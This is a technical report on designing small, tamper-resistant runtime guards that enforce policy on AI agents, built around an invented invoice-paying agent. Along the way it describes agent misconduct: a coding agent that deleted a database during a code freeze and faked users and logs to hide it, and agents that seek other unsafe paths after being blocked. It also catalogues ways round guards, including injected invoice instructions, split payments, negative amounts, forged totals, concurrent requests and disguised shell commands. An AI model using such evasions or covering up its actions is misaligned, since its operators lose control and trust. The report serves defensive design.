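# Design requirements for small tamper-resistant runtime guards that enforce policy on automated systems

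## What a runtime guard is and what is required of it

A runtime guard is a small component that stands between an automated system and the outside world and allows or refuses each consequential action when the system attempts it. Engineers developed the idea in the early 1970s for shared computers, where one user might try to read another's files. The same problem now comes up with software agents, which are programs built around a language model that can send messages, change databases and spend money with nobody watching each step.

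In this report, the *guarded system* is the automated system whose actions the guard checks. The guard's designer treats that system as untrusted. An *effect* is a change outside the guarded system, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Reading an invoice or drafting a reply has no effect. The *policy* is the written rules from which the guard derives its decisions.

### The invoice agent

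For example, an invented company, the operator, lets a software agent pay its suppliers through a bank. The agent makes 400 payments a day. The policy permits payments only to suppliers on a list that the operator keeps, up to $10,000 per payment and $50,000 per day.

With a daily limit of $50,000, 400 payments can average at most $125 each, and five payments at the $10,000 maximum use up the whole day's allowance. The daily limit also caps the worst loss in a day at $50,000, whereas an agent bound only by the per-payment limit could send 400 payments of $10,000, or $4 million, before anyone looked at the account.

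Suppose an invoice arrives by email. The agent reads it, picks out the supplier and the amount, and proposes paying $840 to supplier 117. Nothing outside has changed yet. The proposal goes to the guard, which looks for supplier 117 on the list, compares $840 with $10,000, and adds $840 to the total it has already allowed that day. If the payment passes all of these checks, the guard records the new total and sends a payment order to the bank, using a credential (a secret that the bank accepts as proof of the company's authority) that the agent does not have. The bank debits the account and passes the money on. Once the transfer settles, it is final, and the company can get its money back only if the supplier is willing to return it. If the payment fails any check, the guard sends nothing to the bank and returns a refusal to the agent.

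The agent may make a mistake, such as reading $1,250.00 as $125,000. It may be misled by text it reads, such as an invoice line that directs payment software to pay the supplier's new sister company. Or it may be hostile and work steadily towards getting money out. The operator is trusted to write the policy in good faith, and the bank is trusted to carry out the orders it receives and no others.

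The guard does not have to distinguish between these agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, made the same simplification for people. Its expert panel used the term "malicious user" partly to avoid futile arguments over motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. A guard designed to stop a hostile agent from taking forbidden actions also stops a confused one. It does not prevent harm from actions the policy permits, so a hostile agent can still send $50,000 a day to listed suppliers for goods that nobody ordered.

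### Anderson's three requirements

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time and to write their own programs on it. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and a privilege such as "read" or "write" in each cell. Anderson called a working implementation a "reference validation mechanism" and set three requirements for it.

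It must be tamper proof. The report calls this one obvious: if someone can alter the checker, its verdicts are worth nothing.

The guard must always be invoked. Any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security apparatus, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small. Suppose a company's finance department keeps a script for urgent payments that uses its own bank credential and bypasses the guard. The account's security now depends on the script too, so someone has to examine it as strictly as the guard itself.

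The mechanism must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and its builder must be able to assure that those tests are complete. In the second volume, Anderson makes the stronger claim that showing the mechanism is complete and correctly implemented amounts to being able to prove it correct.

The report then compares the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every reference. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the checker, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson notes only that a number of penetration exercises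 against the system had succeeded, and adds that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

That is good evidence that systems which miss the requirements fail, but weaker evidence that a system which meets them will withstand attack, because the panel was writing a research plan and had no finished example to show. The requirements rest on argument, though the argument is hard to fault because each requirement closes a route by which a forbidden action could get through.

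Calling a guard "tamper proof" also requires stating a threat model. The invoice guard must withstand anything the agent can do, but it need not withstand the operator, who can switch it off.

### Principles for the design

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with such systems, four of which apply directly to guards.

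*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Normal use does not reveal a flaw that opens an improper path, because normal users do not try such paths. An operator cannot learn from four hundred good payments a day whether the guard would stop a bad one. Someone has to read the code line by line to find such flaws, which is only practical when there is little code.

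*Fail-safe defaults* means that the guard refuses an action unless a rule permits it. For example, a guard might pay only suppliers on an approved list. If the operator forgets to list an honest supplier, the guard refuses the invoice and the supplier calls about it. If the guard instead paid everyone except known fraudsters, it would pay any fraudster the operator forgot to list, and quite possibly nobody would notice.

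*Complete mediation* means that no effect can occur without passing the guard. It restates Anderson's "always invoked" and adds details that builders often miss. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are also wary of reusing the results of earlier checks. A guard that relies on last week's check that supplier 117 was on the list will keep allowing payments to that supplier after the operator has removed it.

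*Least privilege* means giving every program only the rights its job requires. The agent only needs to propose payments, so it gets no bank credential. The guard only needs to order payments from one account, so its credential should not let it open new accounts or raise the overdraft.

Open design, one of the other four principles, means that the protection must not depend on the attacker's ignorance. A hostile agent will find the $10,000 limit by trial and error if it has not already read it somewhere, and the guard must work just as well afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder offer all of these principles as warnings more than as absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs careful review but may be fine.

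### Deciding and enforcing

A decision is an answer, either "allow" or "refuse", and enforcement is whatever stops a refused payment from going through. The two are easy to confuse, and much of what people sell or describe as a guard only makes the decision.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as an impenetrable wall around the thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Their simplest example is computer memory. A register holds the range of addresses that a program may use, and hardware compares each address with that range. The comparison is the guard, and the wall is the wiring that leaves the program no other way to reach the memory. In the invoice example, the guard's comparison with $10,000 is perhaps one line of code, and the wall is the fact that only the guard holds the bank credential. If the agent also had a copy of the credential, it could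 make payments without the guard's approval.

In the memory example, a program that could load a new range into the register could make forbidden addresses pass the comparison, so a separate mechanism controls who may load it. A designer must therefore check who has access, who can change the record of who has access, and who can change who may change it. If the invoice agent maintains the supplier database and the guard reads its list from there, the agent can pay a stranger by first adding them to the list.

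The result is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a protected subsystem, in which programs and data are sealed together so that outsiders can reach the data only by calling the programs at specified entry points. The invoice guard keeps the credential, the supplier list and the day's total inside, and offers the agent one entry point, "propose a payment". This restriction helps a great deal, but the agent can still attack the guard through that entry point. Anderson observed that a user confined to a restricted system can still probe it with nonsense parameters, commands out of order and unexpected interruptions. For example, a proposal to pay minus $9,000 is under the per-payment limit. If the guard sends it on and adds it to the day's total, the total falls by $9,000 and the agent can spend that much more.

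### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the operator depends on it, whether or not it deserves the trust.

The invoice guard's base is larger than the guard itself. It includes the operating system and the machine it runs on, the store that holds the day's total, the clock the guard uses to detect a new day, the tool staff use to edit the supplier list, and the connection to the bank. It also includes the tools used to build the guard, such as compilers, which Anderson wanted either certified free of hidden entrances or checked by independently examining their output. The agent, its language model and the text of the invoices are outside the base, and the design aims to keep them there, so that any of them can misbehave in any way without breaking a rule of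 the policy.

The size of the trusted computing base is a quick test of whether a guard is really small. A guard with five hundred lines of checking code still has a very large trusted computing base if it depends on a web framework, a database and a general-purpose operating system. Anderson's report describes the same problem in a query system that properly checks every request to a database but runs on ordinary commercial software. A hidden entrance anywhere in that software could suspend the checks, so the report concluded that everyone who designed or maintained the software had to be cleared and highly reliable.

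### Why an instruction or a built-in filter is not a guard

The simplest way to impose the policy is to instruct the agent never to pay more than $10,000 and never to pay anyone who is not on the list. A well-trained model will mostly comply, but nothing between the agent and the bank checks payments against the instruction, so a payment that breaks it still goes through. The instruction is not tamper-proof either, because the model receives it as text along with the text of every invoice, and a supplier could write an invoice that persuades the model to break it. Verifying that the model always follows the instruction would require analysing the whole model.

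Training the model to behave well has much the same weakness. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that training optimises a learned stand-in for human preferences and so produces only a statistical tendency, whereas consequential actions need an enforced rule. The paper takes its cases from press reports and incident databases. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide it. Whatever form the freeze took, nothing between the agent and the database blocked the command. In another, reports blamed an agent for a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. The two accounts have nearly the same implication for guard design, because working access controls would have stopped the agent too.

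Ng and colleagues seem too hopeful when they argue that people can observe the failure of a formal rule and repair it within hours, whereas failures of training go unnoticed. This is true when a rule blocks too much, but a rule that allows too much also fails unnoticed, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted line-by-line inspection.

A filter inside the agent's own program is a more serious candidate. It can be a short piece of ordinary code that compares the amount with $10,000 before the program calls the bank. But the same program contains the bank credential, so an agent that can run its own code can call the bank directly or rewrite the filter. Declaring the whole program to be the guard repeats the problem with GCOS III, because the agent becomes part of what must be verified. The case is less clear-cut when the model can only emit text and a separate program acts on it. That program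 may qualify if nothing the model writes can alter it and it is small enough to check, but the programs around commercial agents tend to be large.

Instructions and filters are still useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals that reach the guard, and therefore the number of refusals that someone has to sort out. Saltzer and Schroeder called such features mistake prevention and thought it was wrong to claim that a system with only these features provides any security.

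### What the builder has to decide

Anderson's three requirements become three engineering problems. For the guard to be "always invoked", it has to sit on the agent's only route to the bank. For it to be "tamper proof", designers have to work out how much separation between processes or machines will keep the agent from tampering with it. The guard still has to be small, and designers also have to show that it is correct.

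Checking payments is harder than looking up a cell in a table, and it raises three more problems. First, the policy must be enforceable. A guard that receives only proposed payments cannot enforce a rule such as "pay only for goods we really needed". Second, decisions must be deterministic, meaning that the same policy, recorded state and request always give the same answer. This is easy with a fixed table of privileges, but not with a running daily total that 400 payments a day draw on. Third, the guard must fail safely. Anderson assumed hardware that works properly or tolerates its own faults, and left other failures outside the concept. The operator of the invoice agent cannot assume that, and must decide in advance what happens to the day's invoices when the guard stops responding.

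## Writing a policy that a guard can enforce

To write a policy, the operator lists every effect the agent can cause, marks the irreversible ones and states the condition under which each may happen. An effect is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take more money or effort than the operator will accept. Suppose the company also lets the invoice agent reply to suppliers' emails and mark invoices as paid in the accounts. A clerk can correct a wrong entry in the accounts later, so the operator might allow those entries freely and have someone review them afterwards. Nobody can recall a settled payment or an email that a supplier has already read, so the conditions for payments and emails must hold before the agent sends them.

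The list should describe effects by what changes in the world, such as money leaving a bank account. Money can leave by transfer, standing order, card or direct debit, and a rule that covers only transfers does not restrict the other three.

Each condition must also rest on facts that the guard can obtain. A guard cannot check "Pay only for goods we really needed." A close substitute is "Pay only against a purchase order that a member of staff has entered," which the guard can check with a lookup. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written specifications of agent skills, relies on rules of this kind. They require an earlier step before an action, require someone to meet a duty before a release, or forbid data from flowing to a certain place.

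### What a monitor can enforce

Even a guard that has the right facts cannot enforce every sensible rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the standard account of this limit, studies mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or might have done instead. Firewalls, reference monitors and the invoice guard all belong to this class.

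Schneider defines a policy broadly, as any test on the set of runs that a program can produce, and then derives three requirements that the test must meet for a monitor to enforce it. The test must apply to each run separately, because the monitor observes only the run in progress. A run that has violated the policy must remain a violation whatever follows, because the program might halt before a later step could repair it. And every run that violates the policy must do so after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to intervene at a definite step.

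A rule that meets all of these conditions is a *safety property*, which means that a violation always shows at a definite point in the sequence of actions. "No payment above $10,000" is an example. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. There are some safety properties it cannot enforce, including some rules about deadlines.

Schneider's monitor terminates the offending program, whereas the invoice guard refuses one payment and lets the agent continue. Schneider argues that allowing this milder response does not change which policies the monitor can enforce. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) reaches a matching result for agents that use tools. If a guard must decide before an irreversible action and must never block a run that obeys the policy, it can enforce exactly the safety properties it can check from its record of past actions.

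The rule "every valid invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, a later payment would still satisfy the rule, so the rule is never definitely violated, and a monitor cannot wait to see whether the payment comes. A guard also cannot enforce the rule by refusing actions, since a guard that refused everything would stay within all the limits and pay nobody. Schneider makes the same point about a shop. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

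### Security automata

Schneider writes enforceable rules as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state lists the steps it accepts and the state each step leads to. If the current state doesn't list the program's next step, the monitor stops the program.

His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where it accepts every step. A FileRead moves it to a "file read" state, and any other step leaves it where it is. In the "file read" state, it accepts every step except Send, and no step leads back to the first state. A program can therefore send ten messages and then read a file, but it is blocked if it tries to send another message after that.

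An automaton that has to remember a sum of money has too many states to draw. Schneider therefore keeps the state in variables and writes each transition as a condition followed by an update. If the condition holds for the current variables and the proposed step, the step goes ahead and the update changes the variables.

When several monitors check the same program, a step goes ahead only if all of them accept it, so together they enforce the conjunction of their policies. The operator can therefore write the supplier list, the payment limit and the daily limit as separate rules, and a rule added later can only make the guard refuse more steps.

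Some payment systems instead approve an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, uses this rule so that each policy can grant one specific power. If the operator of the invoice agent wrote a $40,000 emergency policy on such a system and forgot to remove it, the agent could keep making payments up to that amount, even if its other policies set lower limits. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions. That can work, but the person has to judge each new policy as though no other limit existed. For spending caps, requiring every policy to permit a payment seems the better default.

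### Rules that need a stand-in

Information flow is the best-known policy that a guard cannot check by examining one run at a time. Suppose the operator wants the agent's payments to reveal nothing about the company's payroll, and the agent pays a supplier $840.17. Whether the 17 cents reveal anything about the payroll depends on what the agent would have paid if the payroll had been different, and the guard never observes that other run.

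A guard can enforce a stricter rule than the one the operator wants. Schneider points out that ruling out additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor may always enforce a stronger policy than necessary. For example, "No Send after FileRead" can replace "do not leak the contents of files in messages", but it also blocks every harmless message the program would have sent after reading a file. In the extreme case, a policy that forbids everything is perfectly secure but prevents the program from doing any useful work.

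To protect the payroll secret, the operator could require every payment to match a purchase order to the cent. The agent could then signal only through the order and timing of payments, but the guard would also block payment to an honest supplier who added $12 for postage. Blocking a legitimate action is a *false refusal*, and the operator should estimate how many a stand-in will cause before adopting it.

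An availability rule such as "nobody waits forever for the resource" has the same problem as the rule about invoices, because no finite wait definitely violates it. Limiting the wait to, say, 30 days makes the rule a safety property, since a wait that reaches day 31 is a definite violation. A monitor still cannot enforce the limit, because it cannot stop time from passing.

### Monitors that hold back and add actions

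Schneider's monitor only accepts steps or stops them. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed *edit automata*, which can also suppress an action while letting the program continue, and insert actions that the program did not take. They judge a monitor by whether it is *sound*, meaning that the outside world observes only runs that obey the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy.

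Edit automata get their extra power by reporting a program's actions as successful while holding them in a queue, then carrying them out once the whole sequence is valid. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. Suppose the policy requires every payment to have a matching entry in the accounts, made either before or after the payment. A payment on its own breaks this rule and a later entry repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment until the agent has made the entry. An ordinary guard can get close by requiring the entry first, but it would then refuse agents that pay before recording.

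Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every *renewal property*, provided that a program can determine whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run keeps returning to points where the run so far is valid. Renewal properties include every safety property, as well as rules about complete transactions, which safety properties cannot express.

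A monitor can hold back an action while pretending to the program that it has happened, but this fails when the program needs a real answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. Ray uses the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A guard that must allow or block an irreversible payment before it happens cannot enforce the rule, because it cannot undo a payment that is never confirmed, and blocking the payment also blocks the runs in which a confirmation would have followed. Holding the payment also fails if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt for the money, because the supplier would never receive the money and so would never send the receipt.

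*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of buffering unrealistic and noted that later research had dropped it. That judgment seems too sweeping for payments, because the invoice guard writes the bank orders itself and most suppliers will not notice if it holds one for an hour.

Buffering does not make "every valid invoice is eventually paid" enforceable, however. Ligatti and colleagues show that if a program can use more than one resource, edit automata cannot enforce a rule that it must eventually close every resource it opens. The program may always open another resource before closing the last, so even a well-behaved run may never reach a point when all of them are closed. Invoices overlap in the same way, and a company that makes 400 payments a day probably always has at least one waiting.

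### Actions the guard can only observe

Schneider knew that clocks were a problem, and in 2012 *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounted for them in the theory. The paper divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only-observable* ones, such as clock ticks, which it can record but not prevent.

Basin and colleagues compare two rules about time. The first forbids a login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks after each failure and blocking logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the rule is still satisfied, but the next tick violates it, and the monitor cannot block a tick. Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but only the login rule is enforceable,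 because its violation is an action the monitor controls. They use this difference to give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for enforceability, whereas Schneider's was only necessary.

The distinction is useful for more than clocks. The bank can deduct its monthly fee without asking the guard, so the guard cannot enforce "the balance never falls below $20,000". If the guard can learn the balance, though, it can enforce "no payment by the agent may take the balance below $20,000". The guard can also observe the operator's changes to the supplier list but not prevent them, so it has to accept them and apply the new list from then on.

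A monitor that can start actions as well as block them can enforce some deadlines. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a data protection law that requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The enforcer cannot prevent the request or stop time from passing, but it can order the deletion before the deadline. The same group wrote a year later that a rule of the form "if A happens, B must happen" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B.

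By this test the invoice guard could enforce "every approved invoice is paid within 30 days", since it holds the bank credential and could pay any unpaid invoice itself on day 29. This would be a poor design because the guard would have to store invoices, decide which are valid and choose among them when the daily limit did not cover them all, which would make it much larger. It would also create payments that no independent component had checked. A separate program with no bank credential can instead list the unpaid invoices for a clerk every morning. If that program fails, the company pays late, but no money goes to the wrong place.

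### The payment policy as an automaton

The policy for the invoice agent needs two state variables. *List* holds the approved suppliers, and *spent* holds the total the guard has allowed today. In the table, *s* is the supplier and *a* is the amount in dollars.

| Step | Can the guard prevent it? | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes to pay *a* to *s* | Yes | *s* is on *list*, 0 < *a* ≤ 10,000, and *spent* + *a* ≤ 50,000 | Add *a* to *spent* |
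| A new day begins | No | None | Set *spent* to 0 |
| The operator adds or removes a supplier | No | None | Change *list* |
| The agent proposes anything else | Yes | Never holds | None |

Suppose *spent* is $41,000. The agent proposes a payment of $9,500, which would bring the total to $50,500, so the guard refuses it and *spent* does not change. The agent then proposes $9,000. The guard allows it, *spent* reaches $50,000, and the guard refuses every further proposal until midnight.

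The guard can check the $10,000 limit from the proposal alone, but to enforce the daily limit it also needs a stored running total. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, warns against a common shortcut in which the calling program looks up the total and sends it to the policy engine with the request. The engine does not control that number, so a hostile agent could supply a false one. Even with honest callers, two simultaneous requests can both pass the check against the same outdated total.

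The operator also has to decide what counts as spent. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, counts only completed payments, so that requests which never lead to a payment do not use up the allowance. But a bank transfer may take hours to settle, so if the invoice guard followed this rule, the agent could order ten payments of $10,000 in a morning while the total was still zero. The guard should instead add the amount to the total when it allows the payment. If the bank later rejects the order, it is simplest to leave the total unchanged until midnight. This occasionally makes the guard refuse a payment it should have allowed, but it never lets the agent overspend.

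*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) illustrates the general principle with a payment ledger, whose recorded limits must always cover whatever the payment provider can still charge, including fees and retries. The policy should state whether fees count toward the limit, because a $10,000 transfer with a $25 bank fee takes $10,025 out of the account.

Resetting the total at midnight also leaves a gap, because an agent can spend $50,000 at 23:58 and another $50,000 at 00:02. Peng's example closes the gap by limiting spending over the past 24 hours instead, but this requires the guard to store the time of every recent payment. An operator who can tolerate a loss of $100,000 overnight may prefer the daily total, which is a single number.

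### The split invoice

Supplier 117 sends an invoice for $30,000. The guard refuses the payment because it exceeds the $10,000 limit, which the operator set so that a person would look at anything larger. The agent then proposes three payments of $10,000 each. The guard allows all three because each is within the payment limit, the total is within the daily limit, and supplier 117 is on the list.

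The guard is working correctly when it lets an agent pay an invoice in instalments, since nothing in the policy forbids this. The agent need not be hostile to do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agent behaviour, reports tests in which models found other unsafe paths after a rule had blocked the direct one. The survey also finds that most runtime monitors for agents give guarantees only for a single step or a short sequence of steps, which is not enough to catch an invoice paid in instalments.

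A cap per supplier fixes the policy. The operator adds a variable *paid*[*s*], the total the guard has allowed to supplier *s* in the current calendar month, and the condition *paid*[*s*] + *a* ≤ 10,000. The first instalment brings *paid*[117] to $10,000, so the guard refuses the other two. Ray shows that a guard can enforce caps of this kind, with one counter for each recipient and period. His counters only rise within a period, which also keeps the policy simple enough for a program to analyse. If a policy has two counters that can fall as well as rise, no program can decide in general whether its rules will ever refuse anything.

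The cap also limits the total loss. With 60 suppliers on the list, a hostile agent can move at most $600,000 in a month, whereas the daily limit alone would allow $1.5 million in 30 days.

A monthly cap on each supplier can block routine payments, and an agent can still get around it. A courier that bills $600 every working day reaches the cap on its seventeenth bill of the month, so the operator has to give that courier a higher cap. An agent can spread an invoice over several months by paying instalments on 31 January, 1 February and 1 March. If supplier 117 has a sister company on the list, the agent can also split the invoice between them, unless the operator gives the pair a joint cap.

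A stricter policy ties each payment to a record. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, argues that limits on the contents of a single request are not enough, because an agent often learns the right recipient and amount only while it works. In its example, the agent may pay only recipients and amounts that appear in the past week's transactions. The invoice guard could likewise allow only the exact amount of an open purchase order, and close the order when it allows the payment. It would then refuse three payments of $10,000 because none would match an open order.

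The record must come from a source that the agent and the suppliers cannot write to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that more discriminating policies of this sort depend on content that an attacker may be able to supply. If the guard took the expected amount from the invoice email, a fraudulent supplier could set its own limit.

### Allowlists and the rule nobody thought to write

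Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours a list of approved suppliers over a list of known fraudsters. The same reasoning applies to kinds of action, and the payment automaton is an allowlist of actions because of the last row of the table. Schneider's file example is in effect a blocklist. After a file read, it accepts any step that the policy's author did not identify as a Send. It therefore works only if the author has found every way to send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider puts it. An agent that tries another path after each refusal is likely to find one that the author missed.

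Allowlists take a lot of work to write. *Tether* (2026), which enforces formal policies on agents, needed 24 rules for its benchmark, plus numerous allowlists and exemptions for particular file paths. Seven of the rules only protected secrets. *Tether* describes writing a realistic policy as tedious and error-prone. The exemptions deserve the closest review because each one allows something that a rule would otherwise block.

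Nobody complains about a missing limit, as they would about a supplier missing from the list. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway to language models that has every spending rule switched on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing". Likewise, if an entry in the invoice operator's supplier list has no cap, the guard should treat the cap as zero, not unlimited.

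An allowlist does not help when a permitted action takes a form that the list's author did not anticipate. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, lets an agent hand part of its budget to a helper and subtracts that amount from the agent's allowance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing over a negative amount. The next version fixed this. In the payment automaton, the condition 0 < *a* protects against the same mistake. It is easy to leave out because legitimate invoices are never for negative amounts.

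The table also doesn't specify the currency, and 9,000 pounds is more than $10,000. It identifies suppliers by number, so an agent that can choose the bank account for each payment can send supplier 117's money anywhere. The list therefore has to include each supplier's account details, and the guard has to use those details.

To find such gaps, Schneider advises deriving consequences from the written rules, running them on scenarios, and comparing the results with what people meant. The easiest way to start is for the operator to write down a result that must never occur and look for the shortest sequence of permitted steps that leads to it. Software can do part of this search. For example, the rules in the table allow the company to pay the same invoice twice in two steps, because no variable records which invoices the guard has already paid. The operator adds that variable and a condition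 that the invoice is not yet in it, then moves on to the next outcome.

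## Making every decision deterministic

The payment automaton gives each step a condition and an update, but a program that implements it can still answer the same proposal in two different ways. Programs often depend on things that no rule mentions, such as the machine's clock or the order in which a database returns its rows. A deterministic guard has no such hidden dependencies. It computes a function of three inputs:

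decide(policy version, recorded state, request) = (allow or refuse, new recorded state)

The invoice guard's recorded state consists of the supplier list, the day's total, each supplier's total for the month and the invoices already paid. The policy version is an input because the operator may raise a limit at 11:00, and the guard may then correctly allow a payment it refused at 10:55.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats whatever an agent's reasoning produces as a proposal and requires determinism only at the boundary where proposals become effects, so the agent itself can be nondeterministic. At that boundary, the same inputs must always lead to the same decision, and an approved action must always lead to the same effect. The paper also requires a complete log that reveals tampering.

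### What determinism buys

Suppose the guard allowed a $9,000 payment to the wrong supplier in March. An investigator can load the policy version and the state from the log and submit the same request again. If the guard allows the payment again, the policy or the recorded facts were wrong. If it refuses, the guard malfunctioned that day or someone tampered with it. Sharma and Shah point out that this replay is reliable only if the log holds every input that influenced the decision.

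Determinism also means that an input that passes a test once will pass every time. In whole dollars, the payment limit and the daily limit give about 500 million combinations of amount and total, which a computer can test in under ten minutes at a million per second. In cents there are 5 trillion combinations, which would take about two months, so the builder would do better to prove that the code is correct for all of them. Such a proof also requires the decision to depend only on known inputs.

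Making a guard deterministic does not make its policy right. If a rule is wrong, the guard makes the same mistake every time, and an attacker who finds the gap can rely on it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks agents' actions against formal rules, and states that it will permit an unsafe action if the policy does. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into rules, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. The model may drop a clause or add a rule that nobody asked for. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a written requirement.

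### Hidden inputs

The clock is the hidden input that most often matters for a daily limit. If the guard reads the time whenever a rule needs it, it can check a proposal against Monday's total just before midnight and then add the amount to Tuesday's. It should read the clock once per request, store the reading with the request and use only that reading. The operator also has to choose a fixed time zone and decide what happens when someone sets the clock back. If the clock went from 00:05 back to 23:55, a guard that resets its total whenever the date changes would reset it then and again at midnight. The guard should reset the total only when the date is later than any date it has recorded.

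The payment rules need no random numbers, but the programming language can still introduce randomness. Some languages deliberately vary the order in which a program reads through a table, so code that acts on the first match it finds may act on a different match the next time it runs.

Network lookups return values that can change. Suppose the guard accepts invoices in pounds and fetches an exchange rate for each one. At $1.28 to the pound, an invoice for £7,800 comes to $9,984, which is within the limit, but at $1.29 it comes to $10,062, which exceeds it. The guard can log the rate it used, or the operator can set one rate each morning and make it part of the recorded state. Setting a daily rate is better because it also removes a network service from the trusted computing base.

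The order of the rules is another hidden input if the guard stops at the first rule that matches. If "pay listed suppliers" came before "refuse suppliers under investigation", the guard would pay a listed supplier under investigation, but it would refuse if the order were reversed. FORGE avoids this by evaluating all the rules. It blocks an action if any rule denies it, allows the action if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, and uses a default if no rule applies. For payments, the default should be to refuse.

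A guard also needs a rule for policies that fail with an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine for Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, ignores any policy that fails with an error during evaluation. Ignoring a policy that permits something is safe, since the worst result is a false refusal. But suppose a policy forbids payment when a supplier's sanctions check reads "failed", and the record for supplier 117 has no such field. If the missing field causes an error, the engine ignores the policy, and another policy may allow the payment. The guard would do this every time, so its decisions would be deterministic but unsafe. The operator can avoid the problem by permitting payment only when the record shows a passed check.

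### One spelling for each request

Two requests can mean the same thing but look different. "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" may be the same supplier, and many paths can lead to the same file, because a path can leave a folder and re-enter it. If the guard stores invoice numbers exactly as the agent typed them, the agent can break the rule against paying an invoice twice by paying it once as "INV-0042" and again as "inv 42".

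The remedy is a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing each request. For the invoice guard, it could have four fields: the supplier's number on the operator's list, the amount in whole cents, a currency code, and the invoice's record number in a register that the agent cannot edit. The guard converts every proposal to this form before applying any rule. Sharma and Shah also put validation and normalisation before all policy and budget checks.

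The guard should refuse any proposal it cannot convert to the canonical form with certainty. "1.250" means 1.25 in some countries and 1,250 in others, so a guard that guesses will sometimes be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A proposal that gives the amount twice, once as 840 and once as 84,000, is also dangerous. Some programs use the first value and others use the last, so the guard might check one amount while the bank's software uses the other. The guard should therefore write the bank order from the canonical form and never forward the agent's text.

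Commands are much harder to put into canonical form when agents type them into a computer's shell, because quotation marks, variables and character codes allow endless spellings of the same command. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that first rewrites such commands into a plain form. In tests of an earlier version, this step alone halved the share of disguised attacks that the checker missed. But the rewriting code has to interpret each command exactly as the shell would, and any difference leaves a spelling that passes the check and does something else. A guard whose only entry point is "propose a payment" does not have this problem.

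### Two payments at once

The worst hidden input is another request handled at the same time. Suppose the guard has allowed $40,000 today, and two proposals for $8,000 each arrive together. Two copies of the guard's program handle them in parallel. Both read a total of $40,000, compute a new total of $48,000, and allow the payment, so the company has now spent $56,000.

| | Check, then record after release | Reserve before release |
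|---|---|---|
| Payment A | Reads $40,000 and passes | Reads $40,000, records $48,000 and passes |
| Payment B | Reads $40,000 and passes | Reads $48,000 and fails, since the sum is $56,000 |
| Money spent by the end | $56,000 | $48,000 |
| Total on record | $48,000 | $48,000 |

If each copy writes back the sum it computed, the record shows $48,000 and the guard will allow another $2,000. A hostile agent could exploit this deliberately by submitting ten $10,000 proposals at once. Starting from the same $40,000, all ten could pass and bring the day's total to $140,000.

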